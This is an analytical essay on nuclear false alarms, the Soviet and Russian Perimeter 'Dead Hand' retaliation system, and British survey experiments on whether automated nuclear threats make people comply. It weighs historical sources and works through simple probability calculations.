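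The second rule encodes Petrov's reasoning, which was sound in his situation but doesn't make a good general rule. It would have worked in 1983, but it would have failed in both American cases, when the computers showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. It would also let an enemy fire a few missiles at the capital without triggering the system.

Requiring satellites and radars to agree would have prevented a launch all three times, if the machine read the sensors directly. But a missile from a nearby submarine leaves little time to wait for a second sensor. In October 1979 a radar mistook a falling piece of a rocket for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call left Odom wondering how to use the "remaining four or five minutes."

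A launch detected by two sensors can also be mistaken for an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one at first seemed to be heading for the United States. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the Soviet Union carried out about 50 to 60 test launches a year. RAND warns that other events, such as the launch of a long-range missile with a non-nuclear warhead, could look like a nuclear attack in both satellite and radar data. A machine could calculate where a missile was going but might have no information about why it was fired.

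Waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating, as Kahn's Doomsday Machine did, makes sense only for a state that can still strike back after an attack. After the June alarms, Odom urged the White House in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* to invest in surviving a large attack, so that a president could respond "at a time of our choosing" rather than in the few minutes that NORAD's warnings allowed.

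### How likely an alarm is to be real

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that a sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, that a real attack comes on one day in a million, and that the sensor detects 99 percent of attacks. In a million days, it would correctly report about one attack and give about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm was real would be

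0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 1 in 1,000.

The false-alarm rate in this example is close to an actual one, but the rate of real attacks is a guess. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since the United States switched on its main missile-warning radars in 1960. That is about one every two and a half years, or slightly more than one day in 1,000. If a false alarm is anything that led to a Threat Assessment Conference, the rate was much higher by 1980, with four in 18 months.

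If a second sensor is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once in a million days, and both will detect about 98 percent of real attacks. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to 0.98 / (0.98 + 1), or about one in two. In practice, the false alarms would have to come within minutes of each other, which is much less likely, so agreement between truly independent sensors would be even stronger evidence.

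A shared computer can remove most of this benefit, because one fault can make both sensors appear to report an attack.

| Evidence of an attack | Real attacks detected in a million days | False alarms in a million days | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two independent sensors | 0.98 | 1 | About 1 in 2 |
| Two sensors, with a tenth of each one's false alarms coming from a shared computer | 0.98 | 101 | About 1 in 100 |
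| Two sensors, with all false alarms coming from a shared computer | 0.98 | 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Adding a third sensor to the same computer would barely help, since the shared fault would affect that one too. Something like this happened in November 1979, when, according to Smith, the test included artificial launch messages from both satellites and radars. NORAD's display alone would therefore have shown launches detected by two kinds of sensor. Officers found the mistake because they could also get data that had not passed through NORAD's computer.

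AI might reduce false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests that it could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or recognize that a sensor was faulty. If it removed 90 percent of the false alarms in the example without missing more attacks, about 1 in 100 alarms would be real instead of 1 in 1,000. Even then, a single alarm would be a terrible basis for launching missiles. If one AI system interpreted the data from every sensor, all their warnings would also depend on a shared computer. The system might fail on something absent from its training data, as the rare reflection of September 1983 would have been. Agahi notes that AI can lack the political and military context needed to judge a threat, and AI has already contributed to errors in recent military operations.

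Repeated false alarms are dangerous with human operators too. Brown told Carter he was determined that false alarms would not lead anyone to ignore a real one. People who have learned that almost every alarm is false are usually right to doubt the next one, but that habit could be fatal in an actual attack.

### VRYAN and the war scare

The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack on a given day from one in a million to one in 1,000, a single sensor's alarm would be real about half the time. An officer who thinks war is coming therefore has good reason to take the same five missiles on a screen much more seriously.

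In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began developing a computer model to help estimate the danger. The program was called VRYAN, or RYAN, after the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The model used about 40,000 weighted pieces of data to compare Soviet and American strength. In 1981 its results suggested that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War and that the United States might soon be in a dominant position. In a speech that year, published by the National Security Archive (2018), KGB chairman Yuri Andropov said the agency's "main objective" was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike.

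An order to look for signs of an attack tends to produce them. Suppose that analysts watch for ten independent signs, each of which appears on 10 percent of peaceful days and on 50 percent of days before an attack. On an average peaceful day, one sign will appear and nine won't. The one that appears makes an attack five times more likely, in terms of odds. But each of the nine missing signs makes it less likely, and taken together the evidence reduces the odds to about a fortieth of what they were:

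(0.5 / 0.1) × (0.5 / 0.9)⁹ ≈ 1/40.

If agents report only the sign they found, the computer will raise its estimate of the danger when it should lower it. More computing power wouldn't help, because the computer never receives the evidence they left out.

In November 1983, a few weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO practiced the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some Soviet leaders feared the West might use that autumn's exercises as cover for a first strike. On November 9, American satellite photographs showed fully armed Soviet fighters on alert in East Germany, according to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. A 1990 report by the president's intelligence advisory board, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that the United States might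 have accidentally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger."

*WarGames for real* (2015) goes further and blames the KGB's computer program, VRYAN, for nearly triggering a nuclear war. The evidence does not support that claim. Other documents collected by the National Security Archive suggest that some Soviet leaders did not expect a first strike and were "rattling their pots and pans," partly to stop the United States from putting new missiles in Western Europe. Probably some leaders were afraid and others found the fear useful. VRYAN did not control any missiles, and the Soviet leaders had plenty of other reasons to be nervous, but the program was dangerous because it could make their fears look like the result of a calculation.

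### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

In the popular account, Petrov saved the world. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) says that Soviet protocol would have been to retaliate and that he decided not to report the missiles to his superiors. Petrov told the BBC he knew that "nobody would be able to correct my mistake."

This probably overstates his role. Petrov could not launch anything, and at least three levels of command stood between his bunker and a decision. The computer may have sent the alarm to the General Staff automatically, and Forden and colleagues note that the staff seem to have called him to ask for more information. Soviet forces were also organized mainly to retaliate after an attack rather than to launch on warning. Even if the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would most likely have sent a preliminary command to ready the forces, then waited for nuclear explosions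 on Soviet territory.

But three levels of officers are not three independent checks if they all rely on the same satellite. Petrov's center existed to tell the officers above him whether the satellite's data were sound, so if he had confirmed the alarm, he could have misled all of them. The radars were a better safeguard because they would have shown a few minutes later that no missiles were coming. By then, Soviet forces might already have been preparing for war, and American sensors might have detected the preparations.

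Petrov's superiors would also have judged the alarm in a year when some of them feared an American attack. Podvig argues that when there is very little time to respond, assessing a warning and deciding what to do have to become almost automatic, which leaves little chance to catch an error. The Soviet plan to wait for explosions gave people more time, and it probably protected against nuclear war more than any one officer did. Petrov stopped a computer's mistake from going up the chain of command with a human expert's approval, though he most likely did not prevent a launch that night.

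## Perimeter: the Soviet system for retaliation after the leadership is dead

Waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating protected the Soviet Union against false alarms, but the first explosions might kill everyone who could order the retaliation. Soviet engineers built Perimeter, better known in the West as the Dead Hand, to solve this problem. Once the leaders are dead and ordinary communications have failed, officers in a protected command post can launch rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets cross the country, they broadcast a launch order to the surviving nuclear missiles. Perimeter is probably the closest any state has come to automated launch, though specialists still disagree about how much of the decision it leaves to people.

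### Why the leaders were the weak point

In the 1960s Soviet planners gave little thought to how they would command a nuclear war. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that they assumed they would have time in a crisis to send orders and, if necessary, delegate launch authority. They first examined the question seriously because of a dispute over strategy between rival missile designers, which insiders called the "small civil war." A government commission settled the dispute by recommending that Soviet forces ride out an attack and then retaliate.

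This suited Soviet geography. The country had no early-warning radars far beyond its borders, so a reliable warning would have left its leaders almost no time to decide before the first explosions. It also suited the weapons of the 1970s, because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. But the surviving missiles would be useless without an order to launch them. An attacker who couldn't hit every silo might do nearly as well by hitting Moscow, in what strategists call a decapitation strike.

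Even a living leader might not have coped well with the decision to launch. In a 1972 exercise, Leonid Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of the country's industry. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button, and asked his defense minister whether it was definitely an exercise. The story comes from interviews in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

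Soviet fear of a surprise attack grew under Ronald Reagan. Thompson (2009) reports in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, a Wired article, that Moscow came to believe the United States was willing to start a nuclear war. Reagan then announced plans for a missile shield, which might fail against a full Soviet attack but still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. In late 1983 the United States also began placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach western Russia in less than ten minutes. Soviet engineers had already started work on Perimeter in the 1970s, but these events probably gave them more reason to finish it.

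### The conditions for a launch

In peacetime, Soviet equipment physically could not carry out a launch order. Podvig describes how that would change after an alarm. The early-warning system would classify the threat as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. A duty officer at the General Staff, the military's top command body, would then set up a conference call that probably had to include the general secretary, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would use terminals in their "nuclear suitcases" to send a preliminary command.

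The preliminary command opens the channels through which a launch order could pass and gives at least one reserve command post conditional permission to issue that order, but it does not launch any missiles itself. The General Staff would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the leaders were still alive and in contact, they would decide what to do, and could choose to do nothing.

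The reserve post could act alone only if it had confirmed nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post. Sensors helped to establish these facts. Accounts of Perimeter mention instruments that detect light, shock waves in the ground, radiation and air pressure, and devices that register a break in communications.

| Preliminary command sent? | Explosions confirmed? | Leaders and General Staff in contact? | What the reserve post can do |
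|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Nothing, because a launch order cannot pass |
| Yes | No | No | Wait |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Wait for the leaders' decision |
| Yes | Yes | No | Order a launch |

These rules protect well against simple failures. If a cable breaks during a crisis, the officers in the bunker keep waiting, because there has been no explosion. If a sensor wrongly reports an explosion, an officer can call Moscow.

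They also leave a gap, because the reserve post would stay locked if missiles killed the leaders before they had agreed on a preliminary command. The leaders could close the gap by sending the command at the start of a crisis, before any alarm, but Podvig thinks they would normally have waited until the warning system detected an attack.

In a rough calculation, sending the preliminary command early makes a false trigger ten times as likely. Suppose that during a crisis the chance of a false alarm leading to a preliminary command is 10 percent, the chance of the sensors detecting an explosion that hasn't happened is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of the bunker losing contact for some innocent reason is 1 in 100. If these failures are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million. If the leaders have already sent the preliminary command, only the other two failures are needed, and the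 chance rises to one in 100,000.

### Rockets that carry an order

Strictly, the name Perimeter refers to the system's command rockets. According to Missilery.info, a website on Russian missiles, the first test launch was on December 26, 1979, with a dummy in place of the transmitter. The rocket was meant to climb to about 4,000 kilometers and come down 4,500 kilometers away. At its peak, it would have a line of sight to the ground for nearly 6,000 kilometers in every direction, enough to cover most of the Soviet Union. The engineers had set aside ten rockets for testing but stopped after seven because the launches had gone well.

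On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in a full rehearsal of Perimeter, but apparently took it for a routine test. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs what happened. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a radio station near Moscow a message that contained part of the unlock codes and allowed the station to order a launch on its own. The station sent an order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

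Perimeter entered service in January 1985, according to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026). Its first command rockets were based in silos. Mobile versions called Gorn and Sirena followed, and a newer one, Sirena-M, was due by 2025.

Blair and Podvig agree that the missiles receiving the signal could launch without their crews, whereas Minuteman crews must check an order and turn their keys. Under Perimeter, the only people left to exercise judgment were in one bunker. If hundreds of Soviet missile officers doubted an order from a command rocket, their doubts would make no difference.

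### Who makes the decision

Blair gave the first public account of the system in 1993, and he described very little human judgment even in the bunker. In his account, the equipment detected the explosions and the loss of contact, then formed and transmitted a launch order. A small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures," but the rest was automatic.

His source was Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command and control. Khodorkovsky, a Russian opposition figure, writes that Yarynich later made an important correction, saying that people in the protected command post still made the final decision. Yarynich and Blair may have had the same officers in mind. A procedure that looks mechanical to an engineer could be a decision for the person carrying it out, if that person is free to refuse.

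The journalist David Hoffman sided with Yarynich in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. He reported that Soviet designers had considered a system run entirely by computer but chose to put a few duty officers deep underground between the sensors and the rockets. Thompson's article, published the same year, also described launch authority passing to whoever was on duty in the bunker, whether a senior official sent there for the crisis or a young officer on an ordinary shift.

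Yarynich was a source for Blair, Hoffman and Thompson, so their accounts are less independent than they seem. Podvig also uses Yarynich's book, but he adds Soviet documents and interviews with another insider, Gennady Khromov, who worked on the Soviet military-industrial commission. He concludes that the Soviet Union never operated the system automatically and that somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. He says no outsider knows how much freedom the officers in the reserve post would have had.

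The evidence therefore best supports the view that people remained in the chain in Soviet times, but they were few and had instructions for exactly this case. Blair himself compared the system to American predelegation, though Perimeter was much more mechanized.

### The automatic versions

Soviet officials considered at least two ways to remove people from the final decision. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) describes the first, drawing on a book by Podvig. Once activated, the command rockets would have launched automatically unless they received an order to stop within a set time. The designers abandoned the idea because they might not have been able to stop the process.

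Such a timer is flawed because silence does not prove that the leaders are dead. They may be alive but have lost their communications. A damaged radio link could have started a nuclear war, with the leaders aware that the timer was running but unable to stop it.

The second proposal appears in a 1985 document by Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party's defense industry department. He complained that officials had neglected the idea of a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" that leaders would activate in a crisis, and he wanted to notify the adversary. Podvig, who published the document on his blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), compares this to Dr. Strangelove's complaint about an unannounced doomsday machine.

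Belyakov's complaint is good evidence that the Soviet Union had no such system in operation in 1985, since he is unlikely to have lobbied for something it already had. It is weaker evidence about what the equipment could do. In 2006 Podvig wrote that the Soviet Union never built the automatic system and that Perimeter had no "automatic response," but in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) he writes that the capability to run automatically existed in the 1980s. The two statements are consistent if, as with BOMARC, the hardware allowed an automatic mode but the leaders never approved its use.

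### What an officer in the bunker could add

Podvig doubts that it matters much whether a person or a circuit takes the final step. If the rule is to launch when certain conditions hold, an officer who turns a key when a red light comes on does the same thing as a wire connecting the light to the key.

But Soviet officers did not always follow such rules. The central command post of the missile forces once sent a preliminary command by mistake. Podvig, citing Yarynich, reports that only one missile division carried out the procedures and raised its readiness, while the others recognized the command as an error.

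Khodorkovsky places the incident in the 1970s, and most of the commanders suspected that something was wrong. Officers at the reserve post would have to decide after losing contact with Moscow, probably during a crisis and after at least one real nuclear explosion, so they would have far more reason to believe the worst and nobody to ask.

Perimeter's duty officers could still make a better decision than an automatic circuit in at least one case. If another country accidentally fired a single missile at Moscow, the warning system might detect it in time for a preliminary command. The missile would then destroy the city, and Perimeter would detect a real nuclear explosion and lose contact with the leaders. Every condition for retaliation would be met, even though nobody had decided to attack the Soviet Union.

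This case also undermines the earlier calculation, because a single accident causes all three conditions at once. Khromov told Podvig that Soviet leaders might have decided that one missile, or even one explosion, was probably an accident and chosen not to retaliate. After a hit on Moscow, they could no longer make that choice. An officer who noticed that there had been only one explosion could wait to see whether another followed, but an automatic system would wait only if its designers had written this into its rule.

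Khromov also said that the designers wanted an unauthorized launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Even if they succeeded, a disastrous launch like the one in the Moscow example could still happen, because it would follow every rule and so would not count as unauthorized.

### Whether it calmed Soviet leaders

One argument for Perimeter is that it made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who feared losing the ability to retaliate might want to launch at the first warning, but could wait if Perimeter was switched on. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Thompson's report that the Soviet Union built the system partly "to deter themselves." One of Thompson's Russian sources, Zheleznyakov, said the point was to cool down the "hotheads."

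The logic is sound. Let *w* be the chance that a warning is real, and *s* the chance that the country can still retaliate if its leaders wait. Launching at once leads to a mistaken war with a chance of 1 − *w*. Waiting lets a real attack go unanswered with a chance of *w* × (1 − *s*). A leader who considers these two outcomes equally bad should launch at once only if

*w* > 1 / (2 − *s*).

If *s* is 20 percent, launching early makes sense once the leader is more than 56 percent sure that the attack is real. If Perimeter raises *s* to 90 percent, the leader needs to be 91 percent sure. In the earlier example of false alarms, one sensor's warning during a severe crisis was real about half the time, which is close to the first threshold but well short of the second.

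There is less evidence that this happened in practice. The argument comes largely from people who worked on the Soviet side and had reason to present their system favorably. Perimeter also entered service more than a year after the war scare of 1983, so it could not have calmed anyone during the most dangerous months of that decade.

Soviet leaders had other reasons to wait. Their rule of waiting for explosions, which Khromov confirmed in notes published by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), came from the ride-out strategy of the early 1970s. According to a Soviet document that Podvig cites, only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If Soviet leaders were satisfied with that much retaliation, they had little need to hurry. Perimeter made it more likely that the surviving launchers would receive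 an order, but the strategy probably explains most of the leaders' patience.

Reassurance can also make leaders careless. Podvig notes that the threshold for sending a preliminary command was not very high, because it was not an order to launch. Leaders who regard the command as a harmless precaution may send it on weak evidence and alarm the other side.

### The cost of secrecy

A secret Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders, but it couldn't deter an American decapitation strike. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union never tried to explain to the United States how its command system worked. He adds that an explanation might have failed anyway, since American officials were skeptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

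Sixteen years after Blair's article, some Americans still did not know about the system or did not welcome the news of it. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

Secrecy was also dangerous because an American planner who did not know about Perimeter might have hoped to end a nuclear war quickly by killing the Soviet leaders or cutting their communications. If a preliminary command was in force and bombs were already falling, that would have removed the only people able to hold back retaliation and met the last condition for the reserve post to launch. Belyakov's plan to notify the adversary would have reduced this danger, but it was part of a proposal for a system in which no person would make the final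 decision to launch.

### Medvedev, Trump and the "Dead Hand"

Russia no longer hides Perimeter's existence. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of its missile forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty. Russian Defense Policy, a blog that follows the Russian military, later carried an Interfax report that Perimeter had been modernized.

Perimeter, also known as the "dead hand," came up in an online quarrel in July 2025. Donald Trump had given Russia a deadline to stop fighting in Ukraine, and Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president who was then deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, called such ultimatums a step toward war. After Trump told him to watch his words, Medvedev wrote on Telegram on July 31 that Trump should remember how dangerous the "dead hand" could be, adding, apparently as a joke, that it doesn't exist in nature.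 The next day Trump announced on his social network that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions." He did not say whether they carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered.

Medvedev's remark lacked almost everything Schelling thought a compellent threat needed. It made no precise demand and offered no assurance. Perimeter was also the wrong weapon for the dispute, because it is a way to retaliate after nuclear explosions in Russia, and nobody could expect it to respond to a deadline or to sanctions. Trump answered with a threat of his own. His submarine order may have changed little, since American missile submarines can reach Russia from their normal patrol areas. Medvedev's remark led to a display of nuclear force within a day and won no visible concession, though one exchange of posts proves very little about automated threats.

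### The bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen

In September 2026 three news organizations reported a large expansion of Object 1335, a bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on more than two million Russian purchasing documents. The Russian military's purchases for the site between 2018 and 2024 included more than 600 kilometers of electric cable and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers. The Insider adds that the documents mention at least 24 underground chambers, and that the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometers apart.

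Danwatch concluded that Russia had reactivated a dormant system, but Podvig finds no sign that it was ever switched off. The Dossier Center found a poster on the history of the site's military unit, which dates the first proposals for the site to 1975–1980 and the start of construction to 1982. Podvig's explanation fits this history better. A Russian colonel wrote that the facility went on combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation, but he may have meant the new equipment. Podvig also sees nothing paranoid in the project, since any nuclear state that plans to retaliate needs a command post that can survive an attack. Object 1335 is one of several such Russian posts, some of them in aircraft.

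Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on the upgrade, wrote that the upgraded system could work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In the automated mode, as Khodorkovsky explains, a person still makes the final decision. In the automatic mode, the leaders switch the system on, and it can retaliate without another human decision once the conditions hold.

Khalin was in a position to know, and his statement is the strongest public evidence that Russia could remove the officers in the bunker from the launch decision, but it is not evidence that Russia's leaders have decided to do so. Like any claim of automation, it could also be a bluff. Russian state media use Perimeter to warn enemies. Two days after the Danwatch report, the retired colonel Mikhail Khodaryonok told the broadcaster Vesti that an enemy could never escape retaliation by paralyzing Russia's leaders.

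The automatic mode does not require AI. A simple circuit can check whether a preliminary command has arrived, whether the sensors have detected explosions and whether a line is dead. Podvig worries more about automation at the start of the process, where computers already help to assess warnings and their assessment could prompt leaders to send the preliminary command. AI could have much more influence there, because that stage involves interpreting uncertain data.

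As long as Russia waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating, even a badly mistaken assessment should not lead directly to a launch. It is unclear whether Russia still waits. In its 2020 nuclear doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons after "reliable data" that ballistic missiles were on their way to Russia or its allies, and in 2024 it extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that these statements are partly meant to keep an attacker guessing, because the geography that made launch on warning so risky for the Soviet Union has not changed. If Russia stopped waiting for explosions, it would lose its best protection against launching on a false alarm like the one in 1983, even if an officer in the bunker still had to turn the key.

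## Do automated nuclear threats make people comply? Experiments in Britain

As far as is publicly known, no state has used an automated launch system to enforce a demand, so there is no direct historical evidence of whether people would comply. Political scientists have instead studied how often threats by nuclear-armed states succeed, and the record gives little reason to expect nuclear threats to compel anyone. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British voters and Members of Parliament (MPs) about how they would respond to an automated threat. Automation made some people more willing to give in, but the effect was modest and inconsistent.

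### How often nuclear states get their way

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons do little to help states compel others. They first published this argument in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and explained it more fully in *Standoffs* (2017), a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion. Their data cover 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the threatening side didn't have to use force.

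By this measure, nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time and other states 32 percent. Nuclear-armed states succeeded only 16 percent of the time when they threatened states without nuclear weapons, which should have been the easiest task. After Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for other factors, such as conventional military strength and the stakes, the gap was small enough to be due to chance, so these figures don't prove that nuclear weapons weaken a threat.

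The failures include the American demand that Iran release the embassy hostages in 1979 and the British demand that Argentina leave the Falkland Islands in 1982. A nuclear weapon can't rescue hostages, and it might destroy the territory a state wants to recover. Using one would also have driven away allies and isolated the United States or Britain, a far greater loss than anything at stake in either dispute, so Iran and Argentina could reasonably assume that neither country would do it.

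Matthew Kroenig got a more favorable result by asking a different question. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he looked only at crises between nuclear-armed states and tested whether the state with the larger arsenal tended to win. He used the International Crisis Behavior dataset and counted each side of a confrontation separately, which gave him 52 observations from 20 crises. He reported in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013) that the state with more nuclear weapons achieved its basic goals 53 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the state with fewer. Kroenig argues that the state with the larger arsenal can accept a higher risk of nuclear war because it expects to suffer less in one.

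### Why the two findings conflict

Much of the disagreement is about which events belong in the data. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85 percent of the crises in Kroenig's source contain no coercive threat. For example, it records the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. It also counts the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, although the attempt to compel Iraq failed and Iraq stayed in Kuwait until an army drove it out.

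Kroenig replied that researchers often can't separate compellence from deterrence. For example, it is unclear whether the status quo before the Cuban missile crisis was an island with Soviet missiles or one without them. He preferred to include every serious confrontation between nuclear states. In an earlier post in the same debate, Kroenig (2013) called the results from Sechser's data "bizarre" because some suggested that weaker states were better at coercion than stronger ones.

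The odd results may arise because states ask for more once they have nuclear weapons. Suppose a state without nuclear weapons asks for a small concession and gets it half the time. After building an arsenal, it asks for a much larger concession and still succeeds half the time. Its success rate hasn't changed, but it is getting more. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for a related problem, that nuclear states might pick harder disputes, and found that nuclear states made fewer demands about territory or leadership than other states did. This supports their case, but it doesn't measure how much each state asked for.

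Sechser and Fuhrmann's data are better suited to studying compellence because every case contains a demand. Kroenig's percentages also come from only 20 crises. By his count, the state with the larger arsenal achieved its goals in 11 of them and the state with the smaller one in 4, so recoding a few crises could change the result. According to *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*, a researcher named Logan reworked Kroenig's models, arguing that stockpile size is a poor measure of nuclear strength, and found that superiority was "not a significant factor in crisis outcomes."

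Most of the cases in both datasets involve states that had nuclear weapons but didn't threaten to use them, so neither dataset directly tests nuclear threats. In *Compelling with the Bomb?*, Downes and Glaser (2024) looked for cases in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use a nuclear weapon. They found only ten such threats since 1945 and judged about 30 percent of them successful. The plausible successes were against Japan in 1945, over Cuba in 1962, and in the Soviet Union's border conflict with China in 1969. With so few cases, the underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

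Downes and Glaser also explain why a state's strength may not predict whether its threat works. A government that expects a nuclear threat and isn't willing to face one will usually back down early. Those that stay in the crisis tend to be determined, so even a strong state may fail to move them. A surprise threat is an exception, because the target hasn't already taken it into account. The published version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), keeps this distinction. A state that announced in the middle of a war that it had automated its missiles would probably surprise its opponents, so under this theory an automated threat might work where an ordinary one would fail.

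### Three threats over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this kind of announcement in surveys. Their scenario is set in 2030, five years after the end of the war in Ukraine. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. They modeled the threat partly on real fears that Russia would use nuclear weapons. American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

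Everyone in the surveys first read a scenario in which Putin makes an ambiguous threat. He publicly warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them, and adds that Russia's radars and satellites could detect either. He doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though the scenario includes a reminder that Russia has a large stockpile.

After answering questions about this version, the respondents read another in which Putin explicitly threatens that Russia will "immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon" against military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft. Schwartz and Horowitz chose one weapon rather than a massive attack because few people would believe a threat that amounted to suicide.

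The explicit threat came in two forms. In the human-controlled form, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated form, "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision," and Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both forms, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, and in the automated form the system was also switched on.

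The ambiguous version let Schwartz and Horowitz test an old disagreement about how explicit a nuclear threat should be. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1956 that open nuclear threats had become unnecessary because everyone already had to take Soviet weapons into account. Other scholars think explicit threats are more believable because a leader who makes one in public and then backs down looks weak at home.

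Schwartz and Horowitz ran the survey three times. In September 2023 they surveyed 800 members of the British public, about half of whom read each form of the explicit threat. In February 2024 they surveyed about 1,060 members of the public, using slightly different wording. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 MPs, who each read both explicit threats in random order. The MPs' party mix was close to that of the whole House of Commons. Schwartz and Horowitz published the work in January 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*.

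### What the public thought

In the 2023 survey, explicit threats were much more believable than the ambiguous one. The share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent. Support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. People also became less willing to support other military actions to help Estonia, even though Putin hadn't threatened to punish those actions.

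In this comparison, everyone read the ambiguous threat first, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the crisis a second time. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that such designs work well, and note that people who like to seem consistent would have changed their answers less.

The comparison between the two explicit threats is stronger because people were randomly assigned to read one or the other. On average, those who read the automated threat put the likelihood of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the human-controlled one. They were also more opposed to crossing the line, with 20 percent strongly opposed, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read that Putin would decide.

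In the 2024 survey, a harder test, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might include some way for a person to stop a launch. People still found the automated threat more believable. They were also more willing to comply with it, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The surveys can't establish that the sentence about the computer's final decision made people give in, because a result that passes a statistical test in one survey and narrowly fails it in another may reflect nearly the same effect. They do show that the effect on compliance is small enough to go undetected in a sample of more than a thousand people.

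### What Members of Parliament thought

MPs responded less strongly than the public. The table gives their average answers. A higher number on the opposition scale means that more of them wanted to respect Putin's line.

| | Ambiguous threat | Human-controlled threat | Automated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
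| Opposition to crossing the line, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia uses one by mistake if NATO doesn't cross the line | Not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs didn't find the automated threat clearly more believable than the human-controlled one, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when a computer would respond. In a group of 117, that difference is about ten people.

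The evidence for this effect is weaker than it first appears. On the full scale, automation increased opposition by 0.18 points. If automation made no difference, chance would produce an increase at least that large about 4 percent of the time. Schwartz and Horowitz had registered their prediction in advance, which justifies counting only increases. A more cautious test that counted changes in both directions would give about 8 percent, which most researchers would not treat as firm evidence.

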